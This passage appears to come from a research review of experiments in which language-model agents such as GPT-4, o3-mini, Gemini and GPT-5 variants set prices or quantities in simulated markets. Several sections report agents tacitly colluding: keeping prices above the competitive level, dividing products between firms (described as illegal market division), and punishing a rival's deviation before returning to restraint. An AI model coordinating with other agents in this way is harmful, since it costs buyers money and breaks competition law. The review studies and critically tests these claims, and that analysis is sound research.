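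These results do not support the position paper's broader claim that reasoning agents are predisposed to collude, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are reasoning models and, at medium reasoning effort, they priced at or not far above the Nash level.

### Prices that fell after 500 rounds

Bagaria and colleagues kept much more of the original design. They used P1 word for word, the same demand parameters, a record of the last 100 rounds, and the files for plans and insights. They changed the models to GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and made each run ten times as long. The agents tried various prices, then gradually undercut each other until prices settled at the Nash level. With o3-mini this took 500 to 700 rounds. GPT-4o took longer, and in some runs had not reached the Nash price after 3,000 rounds.

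The report shows the price paths in charts but gives no average prices, profit figures or statistical tests. It also gives GPT-4o's success rate as a lone seller as 33 percent, which is impossible with the eight runs it describes. Still, a steady fall to the Nash price in all the o3-mini runs would be hard to explain by chance.

The two findings can both be true if prices stay high for several hundred rounds and then fall. The o3-mini agents had not yet reached the Nash price after 300 rounds, the point at which Fish and colleagues ended their experiments. A researcher who stopped there could have reported supracompetitive prices. GPT-4o's high score in *EconEvals* likewise comes from rounds 251 to 300.

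o3-mini found the best price within 50 rounds when it was alone but needed at least ten times as long against a rival, so slow learning in general does not explain the delay. The rival's changing prices may have made the market harder to learn, or each agent's reactions may have discouraged the other from cutting its price. The charts cannot separate these explanations.

How long buyers wait for competitive prices depends on how often firms change them. A delay of 500 to 700 rounds lasts three to four weeks if prices change hourly and about a year and a half to two years if they change daily. Bagaria and colleagues accept that prices could stay inflated for a while in industries that change them infrequently. They also suggest that smarter models will reach the competitive price sooner. GPT-5.2 casts some doubt on this, since it was still charging 1.79 after 300 rounds with the same P1 wording,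 but nobody has reported its price after 700.

### Which differences matter

The choice of model is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. *EconEvals* held the prompt and the tools fixed, and the price index still ranged from 0.04 to 0.71 across models. The prompt's wording also matters, at least for GPT-4, but it cannot explain the Keystone result, because Bagaria and colleagues used the prompt that had produced the highest prices in the original experiment.

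Run length most likely explains that result. The o3-mini runs support this directly, since the same agents charged more at round 300 than at round 700. These studies include no comparable long run with GPT-4 or GPT-5.2, so the question is still open for both models.

Memory is less likely to explain the Keystone result, because the agents had the same kind of record and notes as the original agents. It could matter more in the other two comparisons, one of which gave agents more memory and the other less. Fish and colleagues tested the effect of erasing the notes only with a lone seller. GPT-4o's results as a lone seller suggest that the set-up also matters. It passed every time in *EconEvals*, where it had tools and strong encouragement to explore, but failed in most of the Keystone runs.

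None of these studies changes only the instruction to explore, or runs one model at two effort levels in the same market, so the separate effects of exploration and reasoning effort remain untested. Comparing effort levels would be especially useful because GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 priced low at medium effort, while GPT-5.2 priced high at high effort. Running GPT-5 with P1 and GPT-5.2 with the *EconEvals* prompt, each at medium and high effort, would show how much of the price difference comes from the model.

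The newest model in these two-firm experiments is GPT-5.4, from the first half of 2026. Lee's four-firm comparison dates from October 2026, but it uses each provider's cheapest model with reasoning kept to a minimum. The evidence therefore covers models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced such different prices that this evidence gives little basis for predicting what the frontier models of late 2026 would charge.

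## What happens when the agents choose quantities instead of prices?

Language-model agents also fail to reach the Nash outcome in many markets where they choose quantities, but prices are not always high. In one series of experiments, GPT-4 agents produced as little as half the Nash quantity, and at times the price more than doubled. In another, GPT-4o agents each left one product almost entirely to their rival and made so much of the other that buyers paid less than at the Nash equilibrium. Quantity experiments are fewer and smaller than pricing experiments. Each has its own demand curve, so a result is best compared with the Nash outcome of its own market.

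### Two firms that can each give up a product

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, ran what they describe as the first Cournot market with language-model agents. Two firms each decide every round how much to make of two products, A and B. The price of each product is

P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Neither firm can make more than 100 units in total per round.

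Competition lawyers call it market division when each firm leaves one product to the other, and authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission treat it as illegal.

In this market, a firm with cost c that faces a rival with cost d makes (100 − 2c + d)/1.5 units at the Nash equilibrium. For each product, the low-cost firm therefore makes 46.7 units and the high-cost firm makes 26.7, and the price is 63.3. Each firm earns 1,089 from its low-cost product and 356 from its high-cost one, about 1,444 in total. If each firm instead makes only its low-cost product, its most profitable quantity is 60 units. The price then rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800, about a quarter more than at the Nash equilibrium. A single owner of both firms would choose the same quantities.

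A firm that breaks this arrangement has little to gain. Its best move is to make 20 units of its rival's product, which lowers that product's price from 70 to 60. At a cost of 50 per unit, the intruder earns an extra 200 for the round, while its rival loses 600. If the two firms then returned to the Nash quantities for good, the intrusion would pay only for a firm with a discount factor below

(2,000 − 1,800) / (2,000 − 1,444) = 0.36.

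The injured firm could also retaliate by entering the market for the intruder's own product. This would cost the intruder 600 a round, three times what it earned from the intrusion.

Division is so easy to sustain because the firms' costs differ. If both firms could make both products for 40, an intruder would earn an extra 450, and the threshold would rise to 0.69.

### What the agents did

Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and report results mainly for GPT-4o. Each market lasted 50 rounds, but the agents were not told this number. The agents received up to 30 past rounds of market prices and their own quantities, market shares and profits, and they kept plans and insights as in the experiment of Fish and colleagues. The prompt does not mention cooperation or the number of competitors. It includes the instruction to "think carefully about the total supply produced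 and how it affects the market price", which might encourage an agent to hold output down.

When costs differed, the agents specialised almost at once. Lin and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their mean. It is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both products, 1 for a firm that makes only one, and 0.27 at the Nash equilibrium. In all ten runs, the coefficient was significantly above the Nash value, and the firms made more of their cheaper product than they would at the Nash equilibrium. In one representative run, the coefficient reached 1.

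But specialising did not usually make the firms better off. In eight of the ten runs, they settled on roughly 80 units from one firm and 5 from the other for each product. Total output is then 85 units, well above the Nash total of 73.3, and the price is 57.5. Each firm earns about 1,438, slightly less than at the Nash equilibrium. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents over-produced and rarely tried anything else. But in most of these runs buyers paid less than the Nash price even though the firms had divided the market, which weakens the claim of collusion more than Lin and colleagues allow.

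The agents could have earned more without any cooperation. When its rival makes 5 units of a firm's cheap product, the firm would earn the most by making 57.5 units rather than 80, which would raise its profit on that product from 1,400 to 1,653. The firm's small output of the other product doesn't require an understanding between the firms either. When the low-cost firm is already making 80 units, its rival would earn the most by making only 10, for a profit of 50 a round. The agents may have stayed out of each other's products because those products were already oversupplied.

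Two more measures help distinguish specialisation from harm to buyers. The concentration index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product, which is 0.5 when two firms share sales equally and 1 when one firm has them all. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, which here equals Q²/4 for each product. The consumer surplus ratio compares this surplus with its level at the Nash equilibrium.

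The table applies both measures to the two theoretical benchmarks and to the usual GPT-4o pattern.

| Outcome | Units of each product (low-cost firm / high-cost firm) | Price | Profit per firm | Concentration index | Consumer surplus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 46.7 / 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Full division (joint monopoly) | 60 / 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
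| Usual GPT-4o pattern | 80 / 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 0.89 | 1.34 |

The usual GPT-4o pattern is nearly as concentrated as full division, but buyers gain about a third more from it than from the Nash equilibrium. In one run, which was partway between the usual pattern and full division, one firm took over its cheap product and cut output to the monopoly level, while the other also specialised but kept over-producing.

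Specialisation largely disappeared when Lin and colleagues gave both firms the same cost for both products. Each firm then split its output fairly evenly between the products, though less evenly than at the Nash equilibrium. Specialising in one product each would still raise profits, but by less than when costs differ, and the firms have no cost advantage to guide who takes which product. In one run with all costs at 50, the firms' total output came close to the joint-monopoly level of 50 units per product, compared with 66.7 at the Nash equilibrium. Both firms stayed in both markets and produced less, which is a more familiar form of restraint than specialisation.

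Newer models also specialise. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) reran the game with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the baseline for a governance experiment. They classed half of the 90 baseline runs as severe collusion, but their scale measures specialisation and concentration, not price. With the original costs, the usual GPT-4o pattern would also count as severe collusion on this scale, even though its price is below the Nash level.

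### GPT-4 cuts output against itself

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found clearer evidence of high prices in a market with one product. Their firms choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering production costs. In the two-firm version, the price is 300 divided by total output. The maximum investment of 15 lowers the cost of making a unit from 1 to 0.50 for one round. At the Nash equilibrium, the price is 1, and each firm invests 15, makes 150 units and earns a profit of 60.

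Buyers in this market spend 300 in total whatever the price. If the firms halve their output, the price doubles, revenue stays the same and costs fall. A cartel could therefore always gain by cutting output further, so there is no joint-monopoly price and no way to calculate a price index. Deshpande and Jacobson report everything relative to the Nash outcome instead.

Before GPT-4 played against itself, it and other GPT models played against two computer programs. One program produced the Nash quantity every round, and the other produced its best response to the opposing output from the previous round. The language models received their own past decisions, costs and profit, along with total market output and the price, but not the equations behind these figures.

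GPT-4 reached the Nash output and investment in all three runs against the fixed program, after 30 rounds on average. GPT-4o did so in two of the three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one. Against the best-response program, GPT-4 again succeeded in all three runs, with average prices of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01. GPT-4o's average prices were 0.85, 1.01 and 0.97. Deshpande and Jacobson were surprised that the oldest of the three models did best, and used GPT-4 for the rest of the study.

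When two GPT-4 agents faced each other in nine runs of 300 rounds, they invested close to the Nash amount but cut production, in some cases to half the Nash level. Over the last 50 rounds, average prices ranged from 110 percent to more than 180 percent of the Nash price, and some prices were more than double it. The abstract describes prices as up to 200 percent "above" Nash, which would mean a tripling, but the detailed results support a doubling. Profits were usually above the Nash level too, though not always evenly shared.

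If both firms make 75 units, the price is 2 and each earns 97.50 after investment. One firm could raise its profit to about 110 for one round by making 137 units. Under grim trigger, a discount factor of about 0.26 would be enough to deter this, so patient firms could sustain even the lowest output in these runs, though this doesn't show whether the agents were doing so.

### Was the low output deliberate?

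Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the low output was deliberate, and offer two checks in support. They calculated that the maximum investment was the most profitable choice throughout the nine runs, and the agents had stayed fairly close to it. They also took the agents' quantities from every round and simulated best-response programs taking over from that point. Output came within 1 percent of the Nash level after three rounds on average. They argue that agents that invested so well, and could have reached the equilibrium so easily, must have chosen to hold back production.

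The best-response check doesn't support that conclusion, because it uses a profit function that the agents never saw. It establishes that a program with the right equation could find the equilibrium, not that GPT-4 could. The result also follows almost entirely from the demand curve. With full investment, a firm's best response to a rival that makes R units is

√(600R) − R.

A firm's best response is 137 units when its rival makes 75, 145 when it makes 100, 150 when it makes 150 and 146 when it makes 200. Two programs that each best-respond to the other's last quantity, starting at half the Nash output of 150, would make 137 units each in the next round and just under 150 in the round after. They would reach the Nash output almost as quickly from quantities that an agent had picked at random.

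The investment check is also weak, because an agent can pass it without considering its rival. Full investment saves 0.50 per unit, so it pays for itself after 30 units and is the best choice for any firm making more than 60. Choosing output is harder because the result depends on what the other firm does.

GPT-4's success against the two programs is stronger evidence. With the same instructions, the model found the equilibrium against a predictable opponent but missed it against a copy of itself, so it did not simply prefer low output or misunderstand the task. But the prompt made those tests easier than they appear. It listed each agent's choices from "last time" as 150 units and an investment of 20 percent of its initial profit, which are exactly the Nash choices. An agent could pass by trying a few alternatives and returning to its starting point. The two opponents were also very similar,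 since the best-response program produces between 137 and 150 units for almost any output the agent is likely to choose.

The self-play result is more striking, however, because both agents were shown the Nash quantities at the start and still moved well away from them. Their starting point therefore does not explain the result, whereas agents in the pricing experiment of Fish and colleagues might have started too high and stopped cutting prices too soon.

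Confused learning could still explain the drift. If both agents happen to try 120 units in the same round, each firm's profit rises from 60 to 75, and each agent may conclude that producing less raises profit. If only one had cut back, its profit would have fallen to 58.33, a loss small enough to overlook. The agents could have separated the effect of their own cut from the effect of their rival's by studying total output in their records, but the experiment does not establish that they did. This confusion cannot arise against a fixed opponent, so GPT-4 could have passed the earlier tests and still been misled when playing against a copy of itself.

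A direct test would force one firm to expand output and check whether the other's response makes the expansion unprofitable. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how agents would react to such a move rather than by the outcome they reach. Deshpande and Jacobson did not run this test, and they leave open whether their agents relied on a threat or on "implicit trust". Their experiments establish supracompetitive prices with GPT-4, but not tacit collusion. The experiments ran between August 2024 and March 2025 and included no reasoning models.

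### Larger markets and partial regulation

Deshpande and Jacobson then put GPT-4 in charge of five firms with Nash market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. Unit costs rose from 0.65 for the largest firm to 0.95 for the smallest. In three runs, average prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Nash price. The four largest firms produced less than their Nash quantities, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its Nash profit.

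The smallest firm's behaviour fits ordinary self-interest. At the Nash price of 1 it earns 0.05 per unit, so a price of 1.12 more than triples its margin. If the price were 20 percent above the Nash level while the firm made its usual 50 units, its most profitable output for that round would be about 125 units. The larger firms could also have gained in the short run by producing more, but they held back. Deshpande and Jacobson describe the small firm as a free rider on its rivals' restraint, and take the contrast as evidence that GPT-4 does not choose low output by habit. That inference is reasonable, although every agent's prompt included its own Nash quantity, and three runs are few. Three runs with six firms had a similar pattern, and prices were roughly 8 to 20 percent above the Nash level.

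To study what they call partial regulation, the researchers replaced the agents of either the largest firm or the two largest firms with the best-response program. They ran each version three times with five firms. Prices fell in both versions and came very close to the Nash level when the two largest firms, which together held 60 percent of the market, played best responses. The remaining GPT-4 agents also moved their output closer to the Nash quantities. In the six-firm market, replacing one agent kept average prices within 5 percent of the Nash level, and replacing two brought them down to it.

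Much of this effect would occur even if the other agents did not react. Suppose all five firms produce a fifth less than their Nash quantities, which puts the price at 1.25. If the two largest switch to best responses and the other three change nothing, the price falls to about 1.05. The other agents' reaction therefore needs to account for only the last few percentage points. The policy could still work, and a regulator would not need to control every firm.

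The rule would be difficult to apply, though. The program can calculate a best response because it has the exact demand curve and the firm's exact costs, but a regulator would have to estimate both and keep the estimates current. Deshpande and Jacobson concede that practical and legal limits could make the rule hard to enforce in changing markets.

### Agents that know the payoff formula

In April 2026, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave agents the formula that the earlier experiments had withheld. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple Cournot game where firm i earns

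πᵢ = bᵢxᵢ − xᵢX,

with xᵢ its own output, X total output and bᵢ the value of a unit before the effect of total output. In the main two-firm example, b is 15 for both firms. Each makes 5 units at the Nash equilibrium and earns 25. To maximise their combined profit, each would make 3.75 and earn 28.1.

Both agents began with an output of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. It then cut further to 3.75, the joint-monopoly quantity, and its rival had matched it by the fifth round. An agent that could do the arithmetic gave up profit in the short run, and its rival reciprocated. Restraint is harder to distinguish from confusion in Deshpande and Jacobson's two-firm market, because the agents there had to work out the profit function from experience.

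Yao and colleagues also tested how an agent responds when its rival deviates, which the GPT-4 study did not do. In the sixth round they forced one firm to make 5.625 units, the most profitable reply to the cooperative output of 3.75. The other agent raised its output to 5, which left the deviating firm with a profit of 24.6, less than it would have earned by cooperating. When the researchers then cut the deviating firm's output to 2.5, the other agent went back to 3.75, although 6.25 units would have earned it more that round. A theory of tacit collusion would predict this pattern of punishment followed by forgiveness.

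The agents also cooperated less as the game neared its end. Unlike the agents in most of the other experiments, they knew how many rounds there would be. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in the second-to-last round, and in the last round an agent played its exact best response of 5.25. In theory, perfectly rational players who knew the number of rounds would not cooperate in any of them, so these agents reasoned backwards from the end only partway.

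Cooperation depended on the instructions. When the prompt told agents to maximise profit for the current round only, they settled at the Nash equilibrium. When it simply told them to maximise profit over many rounds, they changed their quantities slowly, and the results depended on where they started. To get cooperation in a companion game about sharing network capacity, Yao and colleagues used a prompt that explained the benefit of joint restraint and advised the agent to signal cooperation, match a cooperative rival and punish one that took advantage. They print no such prompt for the Cournot game and do not say which prompt produced the run described above, or how many similar runs there were. If the Cournot agents had similar advice, their punishment of the forced expansion would show that Gemini can follow a collusive strategy, but not that it would adopt one without that advice.

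Yao and colleagues explain the behaviour by supposing that each agent maximises its own profit, plus θ times its rival's profit, minus a penalty for unequal output with weight γ. If γ is 0, an agent's output reveals θ directly:

θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂) / x₂.

An agent that makes 4 units against a rival's 5 has a θ of 0.4. When each agent makes 3.75 units, θ is 1, which means that each counts its rival's profit as fully as its own. The agents often mentioned fairness in their written reasoning. But one quantity per round is not enough to estimate both θ and γ, so the researchers have to choose which one to hold fixed. For the round in which cooperation resumed, they report a θ of 1 and a γ of 0, but their equation gives a θ of 2 when γ is 0. The model is a convenient way to describe what the agents did, but it is weak evidence of their motives.

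*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) is a possible counterexample to the finding that agents restrict output. It reports that output tended towards the Nash quantities in two- and three-firm Cournot games. However, it describes the experiment as designed "with the assistance of" a language model, so it is unclear whether language models chose the quantities or only helped to build the simulation.

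### How quantity-setting differs from price-setting

An agent that sets prices can usually read its rival's price from the record, but one that sets quantities may have to work out its rival's output. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, agents could divide their own output by their market share to find total output and, with two firms, subtract their own output to find the rival's. In Deshpande and Jacobson's five-firm experiments, agents saw total output but could not tell which rival had expanded. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with more than two firms, agents cooperated when they could see each firm's quantity and acted erratically when they saw only the total. Rivals' outputs affect an agent's profit only through their total, so not knowing each rival's output should not change the agent's best response. It does matter to an agent that is trying to treat each rival fairly or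 punish the right one.

A deviation also has different effects in the two games. In the logit duopoly, a firm that undercuts the joint-monopoly price takes customers directly from its rival, which raises its own profit for the round by 22 percent and lowers its rival's by 41 percent. In the linear Cournot duopoly from the introduction, a firm that expands output lowers the price both firms receive. Its profit rises by 12.5 percent, and its rival's falls by 25 percent.

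Cheating is therefore less tempting in that Cournot market, but the punishment is also weaker. A return to the Nash outcome lowers profit by only 11 percent, compared with 34 percent in the logit duopoly. This is why the Cournot market needs a higher discount factor to sustain collusion, 0.53 against 0.39. A firm punishes by selling more, which lowers the price for every seller of the product, itself included, so it cannot target one rival. Market division lets a firm target the offender by retaliating in the product where the offender makes its money.

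The two games also differ in how a self-interested firm reacts to restraint. When one firm raises its price, its rival's best response is usually to charge more too, but when one firm cuts its output, its rival's best response is usually to produce more. Economists call prices strategic complements and quantities strategic substitutes, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* cites this difference to explain why price-setting industries tend to be more competitive. An agent that copies a price increase may therefore only be serving its short-run interest, whereas one that matches a cut in output, as Gemini did, usually gives up profit for the round.

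The same position paper associates Cournot competition with industries that must plan production far in advance, and Bertrand competition with those that can quickly adjust supply to demand. In a real market, long lead times would delay punishment and so make cheating more attractive. The quantity experiments all lack that delay, because every agent can change its output in the next round.

Lin and colleagues also tried a price-setting game with two products, in which firms could pay to lower their costs. In seven of ten runs, one firm earned enough to invest in both products and dominate both markets. The firms specialised in different products in two runs and charged the same high prices in only one. Market division was much rarer than in the quantity game, even though the prompt told agents they did not need to sell both products. But the two games also differed in demand, costs and investment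 options, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of choosing prices rather than quantities.

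## What happens when products are identical and the cheapest seller takes the whole market?

In theory, price competition is fiercest when firms sell identical products and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Some language-model agents keep prices high even in this market, while others lower them almost to cost.

Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, described the logic in 1883. Suppose two firms have the same cost and charge the same price above it. Either firm can cut its price slightly and serve the whole market instead of half. Its rival then has the same reason to cut, and the cuts stop only when the price equals marginal cost. Two firms are therefore enough to bring the price down to cost, which one might expect only with many firms. Yet real firms often charge well above cost, and economists call this conflict the Bertrand paradox. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium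 Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed explanations, including limited capacity, differences between products (as in the logit market), buyers having to search for prices, and repeated competition.

### What a price grid changes

In October 2026, Bichler and colleagues tested language models in a market with identical products. Each unit costs 0.10 to make. Buyers want 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36 and none above it, so 0.36 is both the price ceiling and the joint-monopoly price. A single owner charging that price would earn 260 a round. Most sellers choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart, and firms that tie for the lowest price share the sales equally.

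On a grid, a firm cannot undercut by an arbitrarily small amount. Suppose n firms all charge k steps above cost, each step is worth δ, and buyers want D units. Each firm then earns kδD/n, and a firm that undercuts by one step earns (k − 1)δD. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as

k ≤ n / (n − 1).

With two firms, k can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are three equilibrium prices: 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. At 0.126 each firm earns 13, and a firm that cut to 0.113 would also earn 13. With three or more firms, only the two lowest prices are equilibria. The price index in this market runs from 0 at marginal cost to 1 at the ceiling, so a duopoly is competitive at any index value up to 0.10.

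Undercutting is much more tempting here than in the logit duopoly. If both firms charge 0.36, each earns 130. A firm that cuts its price by one step earns 247, a gain of 90 percent, and leaves its rival with nothing. In the logit duopoly, the best cut raises profit by 22 percent. Under grim trigger with a punishment price of 0.126, patient firms could still sustain the ceiling, but they would need a discount factor of at least 0.50, compared with 0.39 in the logit duopoly.

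### How older algorithms price

Bichler and colleagues first ran the market with seven older learning algorithms. Three (Exp3, BM-RM and UCB) are bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit on the price they charged. Another three are full-information algorithms, which use the rival's price to work out what every price on the grid would have earned. The last, PPO, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that aims for high total profit over many rounds. They ran every pairing, including each algorithm against itself, ten times for ten million rounds. Prices ended in the competitive range in 25 of the 28 pairings.

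The main exception was UCB against itself, which ended at an average price of 0.343, an index of 0.93. UCB chooses the price with the highest average profit so far, plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. At 0.343 each firm earns about 122 and could earn 230 by dropping its price one step. This version of UCB keeps no record of its rival's prices, so it cannot punish a cut, and the high price is not tacit collusion. A more likely explanation is that, because UCB makes no random choices, two copies can end up testing the same prices in the same rounds. They then always share the market and learn that higher prices earn more. The other two exceptions involved PPO, with an index of 0.25 against UCB and 0.46 against a full-information algorithm called weighted fictitious play.

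Maiti and colleagues prove which kinds of learning force prices down. Their results depend on regret, the extra profit a firm could have earned against the same rival prices. External regret compares a firm's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Swap regret also covers selective changes, such as charging 0.287 in every round where the firm charged 0.300. If both firms' average swap regret shrinks to zero, neither can earn more on average than it would by selling to the whole market at one grid step above cost, which gives a profit of 13 here.

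Low external regret does not guarantee low prices. Suppose the two firms always charge the same price, but that price varies between low and high. A firm that charged one fixed price instead would lose every sale in the rounds when its rival was cheaper, so with the right mixture of prices neither firm has any external regret. In the best such arrangement that Maiti and colleagues computed, each firm earns about 37 percent of the monopoly profit. Low swap regret rules this out because a firm would earn more by undercutting its rival slightly in just the rounds when both prices are high. The theorem shows that some pair of low-external-regret algorithms can keep prices high, but not that ordinary ones will. Exp3, which limits only external regret, ended at 0.126 when it played against itself.

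These algorithms are slow, however. Pairs of full-information algorithms reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds, but pairs without any full-information algorithm took a median of about 600,000 rounds, or about 17 years at one price change every 15 minutes.

### Two ways to put a language model in charge

Most of the language-model experiments used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two main arrangements. The single-price agent (P-R-1) follows the design of Fish and colleagues, with the P1 prompt. It sets a new price every round based on a raw record that includes its rival's prices.

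The distribution agent makes a decision only every 25 or 50 rounds (D-S-25 and D-S-50). It assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices, and an ordinary program draws each round's price from that distribution. The agent reads a table rather than a raw record. Each row covers one price and shows how often the agent charged it, its average sales and profit, and the recent trend. The agent also receives its notes and its previous distribution, but not its rival's prices. With this arrangement, 2,000 rounds take only 80 or 40 calls to the model rather than 2,000.

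When single-price agents played each other, prices stayed high. Over five runs of 300 rounds, the average selling price was 0.322, and buyers received 15 percent of the total gains from trade. The distribution agents' prices started high but fell quickly. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds for each version, the average selling price late in the game was 0.113, one step above cost, and buyers received 95 percent of the gains.

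The researchers tried a range of settings for the distribution agents in self-play and chose the 25-round version because it had low regret and played close to equilibrium, so its low prices are partly a result of how it was selected. The 50-round version is better evidence, because they chose it for high profits and prices from among the settings that did not perform badly on the learning measures. It used the same P1 wording as the single-price agent, and its prices still ended near cost.

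The two arrangements differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues tested the changes separately in the logit market, with five runs for each version. The single-price agents had a price index of 0.97 in that market. Asking for a distribution instead of a single price left the index high, at 1.07. Replacing the raw record with a summary lowered it to 0.53. Hiding the rival's price lowered it to 0.56 on average, although individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Both changes together lowered it to 0.31, and the full 50-round arrangement lowered it to 0.14. The information the agent reads therefore matters much more than the form of its answer, at least in the logit market. Nobody has repeated this breakdown with identical products.

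The agents' notes differed too. With identical products, the single-price agents discussed the rival's behaviour in 94 percent of their notes, for example by mentioning price wars or retaliation. The 25-round distribution agents did so in 34 percent of their notes, and discussed which prices had sold well or badly in 98 percent.

### A search rule that imitates the distribution agent

To explain why the distribution agent's prices fall, Bichler and colleagues built a simple rule that imitates it, called downward-biased belief search. The rule knows nothing about the rival. It works as follows:

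1. For each price, it keeps a running profit score, measured as a share of the monopoly profit. Whenever the firm charges that price, the new score is 82 percent the latest profit and 18 percent the old score.
2. It finds the price that the firm charged most often since the last decision.
3. It lowers the score of every price above that one by 0.096 per grid step. A price that has recently failed to sell loses up to another 0.018.
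4. It turns the scores into probabilities, so that a price scoring 0.05 less than another is about a third as likely.
5. It moves about 18 percent of the probability to the four prices just above the most-used one, so that the firm keeps testing whether it could charge more.
6. It mixes the result with the firm's own recent prices, which receive 55 to 60 percent of the weight. This imitates the agent's reluctance to change.

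Suppose a firm has been sharing the market at a price of 0.230, which earns a quarter of the monopoly profit. Its rival then cuts its price to 0.217. After one round without a sale, the firm's score for 0.230 falls from 0.25 to 0.045. Lower prices that sold well in the past keep their old scores because the firm has not charged them since, so the firm becomes more likely to choose them.

The caution about higher prices then makes it hard to raise prices again. Raising the price by one grid step adds at most 0.05 to the profit score, even for a firm that sells to the whole market, but the rule deducts 0.096 for the increase. Prices therefore rise mostly through the small amount of upward testing, which usually fails if the rival is also searching downward. The separate penalty for failed sales has little effect because its fitted size is close to zero.

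The search rule imitates the agent fairly well. When it replaced the language model in 70 games, its average late price was within 0.020 of the agent's, or about one and a half grid steps. The next-best mechanism, which undercuts the rival's last price by one step, missed by 0.033. However, the agent hardly changed its average price at 78 percent of its decisions, which made the test easier to pass. Over all decisions, a forecast based only on the agent's recent prices was as accurate as the search rule, which did better only when the agent's prices moved.

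Bichler and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the rule, playing against itself, reaches the three equilibrium prices. But the fitted rule depends mainly on caution about higher prices, while the proof omits that caution and relies on the penalty for failed sales, so the simulations are better evidence for the explanation than the proof. The rule does not explain the single-price agents, which appear to consider how their rivals will respond.

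### One agent holds the price up and the other undercuts

The researchers then paired a single-price agent with a distribution agent that updated every round (D-S-1). When both could see each other's prices, prices were low and unstable for about 45 rounds, and then both agents raised them to the top of the grid. The single-price agent charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 rounds. The distribution agent matched that price in two-thirds of those rounds and undercut it by one step in the other third, taking every sale when it did.

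The single-price agent tolerated this. It earned about 87 a round, less than the 130 it would have earned from an equal split but far more than the 13 it could earn at the highest equilibrium price. Its rival earned about 168.

When the distribution agent could not see its rival's price, prices moved in cycles. The single-price agent charged close to the ceiling and lost most of its sales. The distribution agent kept selling and learned that it could charge more, so it gradually raised its price, usually staying below its rival. The single-price agent then briefly undercut it to win back buyers before returning to a high price. The researchers call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". Average prices were lower than in the other run but still far above cost, so hiding the rival's price did not restore competition.

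They also paired the single-price agent with a version that read summaries instead of the raw record (P-S-1), and repeated one of those markets with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The table shows the average selling price and how the profit was divided over the last 100 rounds.

| Opponent of the single-price agent | Model | Opponent sees rival's price | Selling price | Higher earner and its share of profit |
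|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution agent | Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 0.356 | distribution agent, 66% |
| Distribution agent | Gemini 3 Flash | no | 0.260 | distribution agent, 71% |
| Summary-reading agent | Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 0.279 | summary-reading agent, 86% |
| Summary-reading agent | Gemini 3 Flash | no | 0.254 | single-price agent, 75% |
| Summary-reading agent | GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | yes | 0.360 | equal shares |
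| Summary-reading agent | GPT-5.6 Terra, medium reasoning | yes | 0.335 | single-price agent, 96% |

Every row is a single run of 300 rounds. High prices appear in all six, so they are unlikely to be a fluke, but one run per pairing is weak evidence of which agent usually earns more. The researchers did not check whether an agent could have done better with a different strategy, so they do not describe the cycles as equilibria. In three-firm markets that combined the two main kinds of agent, also run once each, prices fell to between 0.112 and 0.118.

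### Language models against standard learners

A firm has little reason to pay for a language model unless the model earns more than a cheaper algorithm would. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds against each of four algorithms (Exp3, BM-RM, UCB and PPO), the 25-round distribution agent took 71 to 72 percent of the total profit. It did so by undercutting its opponent, and late in the game it had the lower price in 57 to 60 percent of rounds.

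Its advantage comes from speed. After 2,000 rounds the older algorithms are still trying out prices across the grid, and many of those prices are high enough to undercut at a profit. Buyers also benefit, but less than they would if both firms had reached the competitive price. They received 72 to 84 percent of the gains from trade in these markets, compared with 95 percent when two distribution agents competed.

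The single-price agent also did well against algorithms that learn slowly, earning 63 percent of the profit against Exp3 and 66 percent against PPO. It also played against a simple rule that raises its price after a sale and lowers it after a round without one, and it matched the rule's price from the third round on. A tie counts as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price and the agent kept following, and both were at the ceiling by round 21.

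Full-information algorithms are much harder to beat. They see the rival's price, so they can calculate that any lower price would have won the whole market, the same price half of it, and any higher price nothing. They therefore learn about all 21 prices each round, while a bandit algorithm learns about one. One full-information algorithm, coin betting, priced a step or two below the single-price agent and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent stopped trying to hold the price up, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Against weighted fictitious play, the agent's share was 46 percent and falling. The agent took 75 percent against a third algorithm, full-information regret matching, but mostly at prices so close to cost that there was little profit to share.

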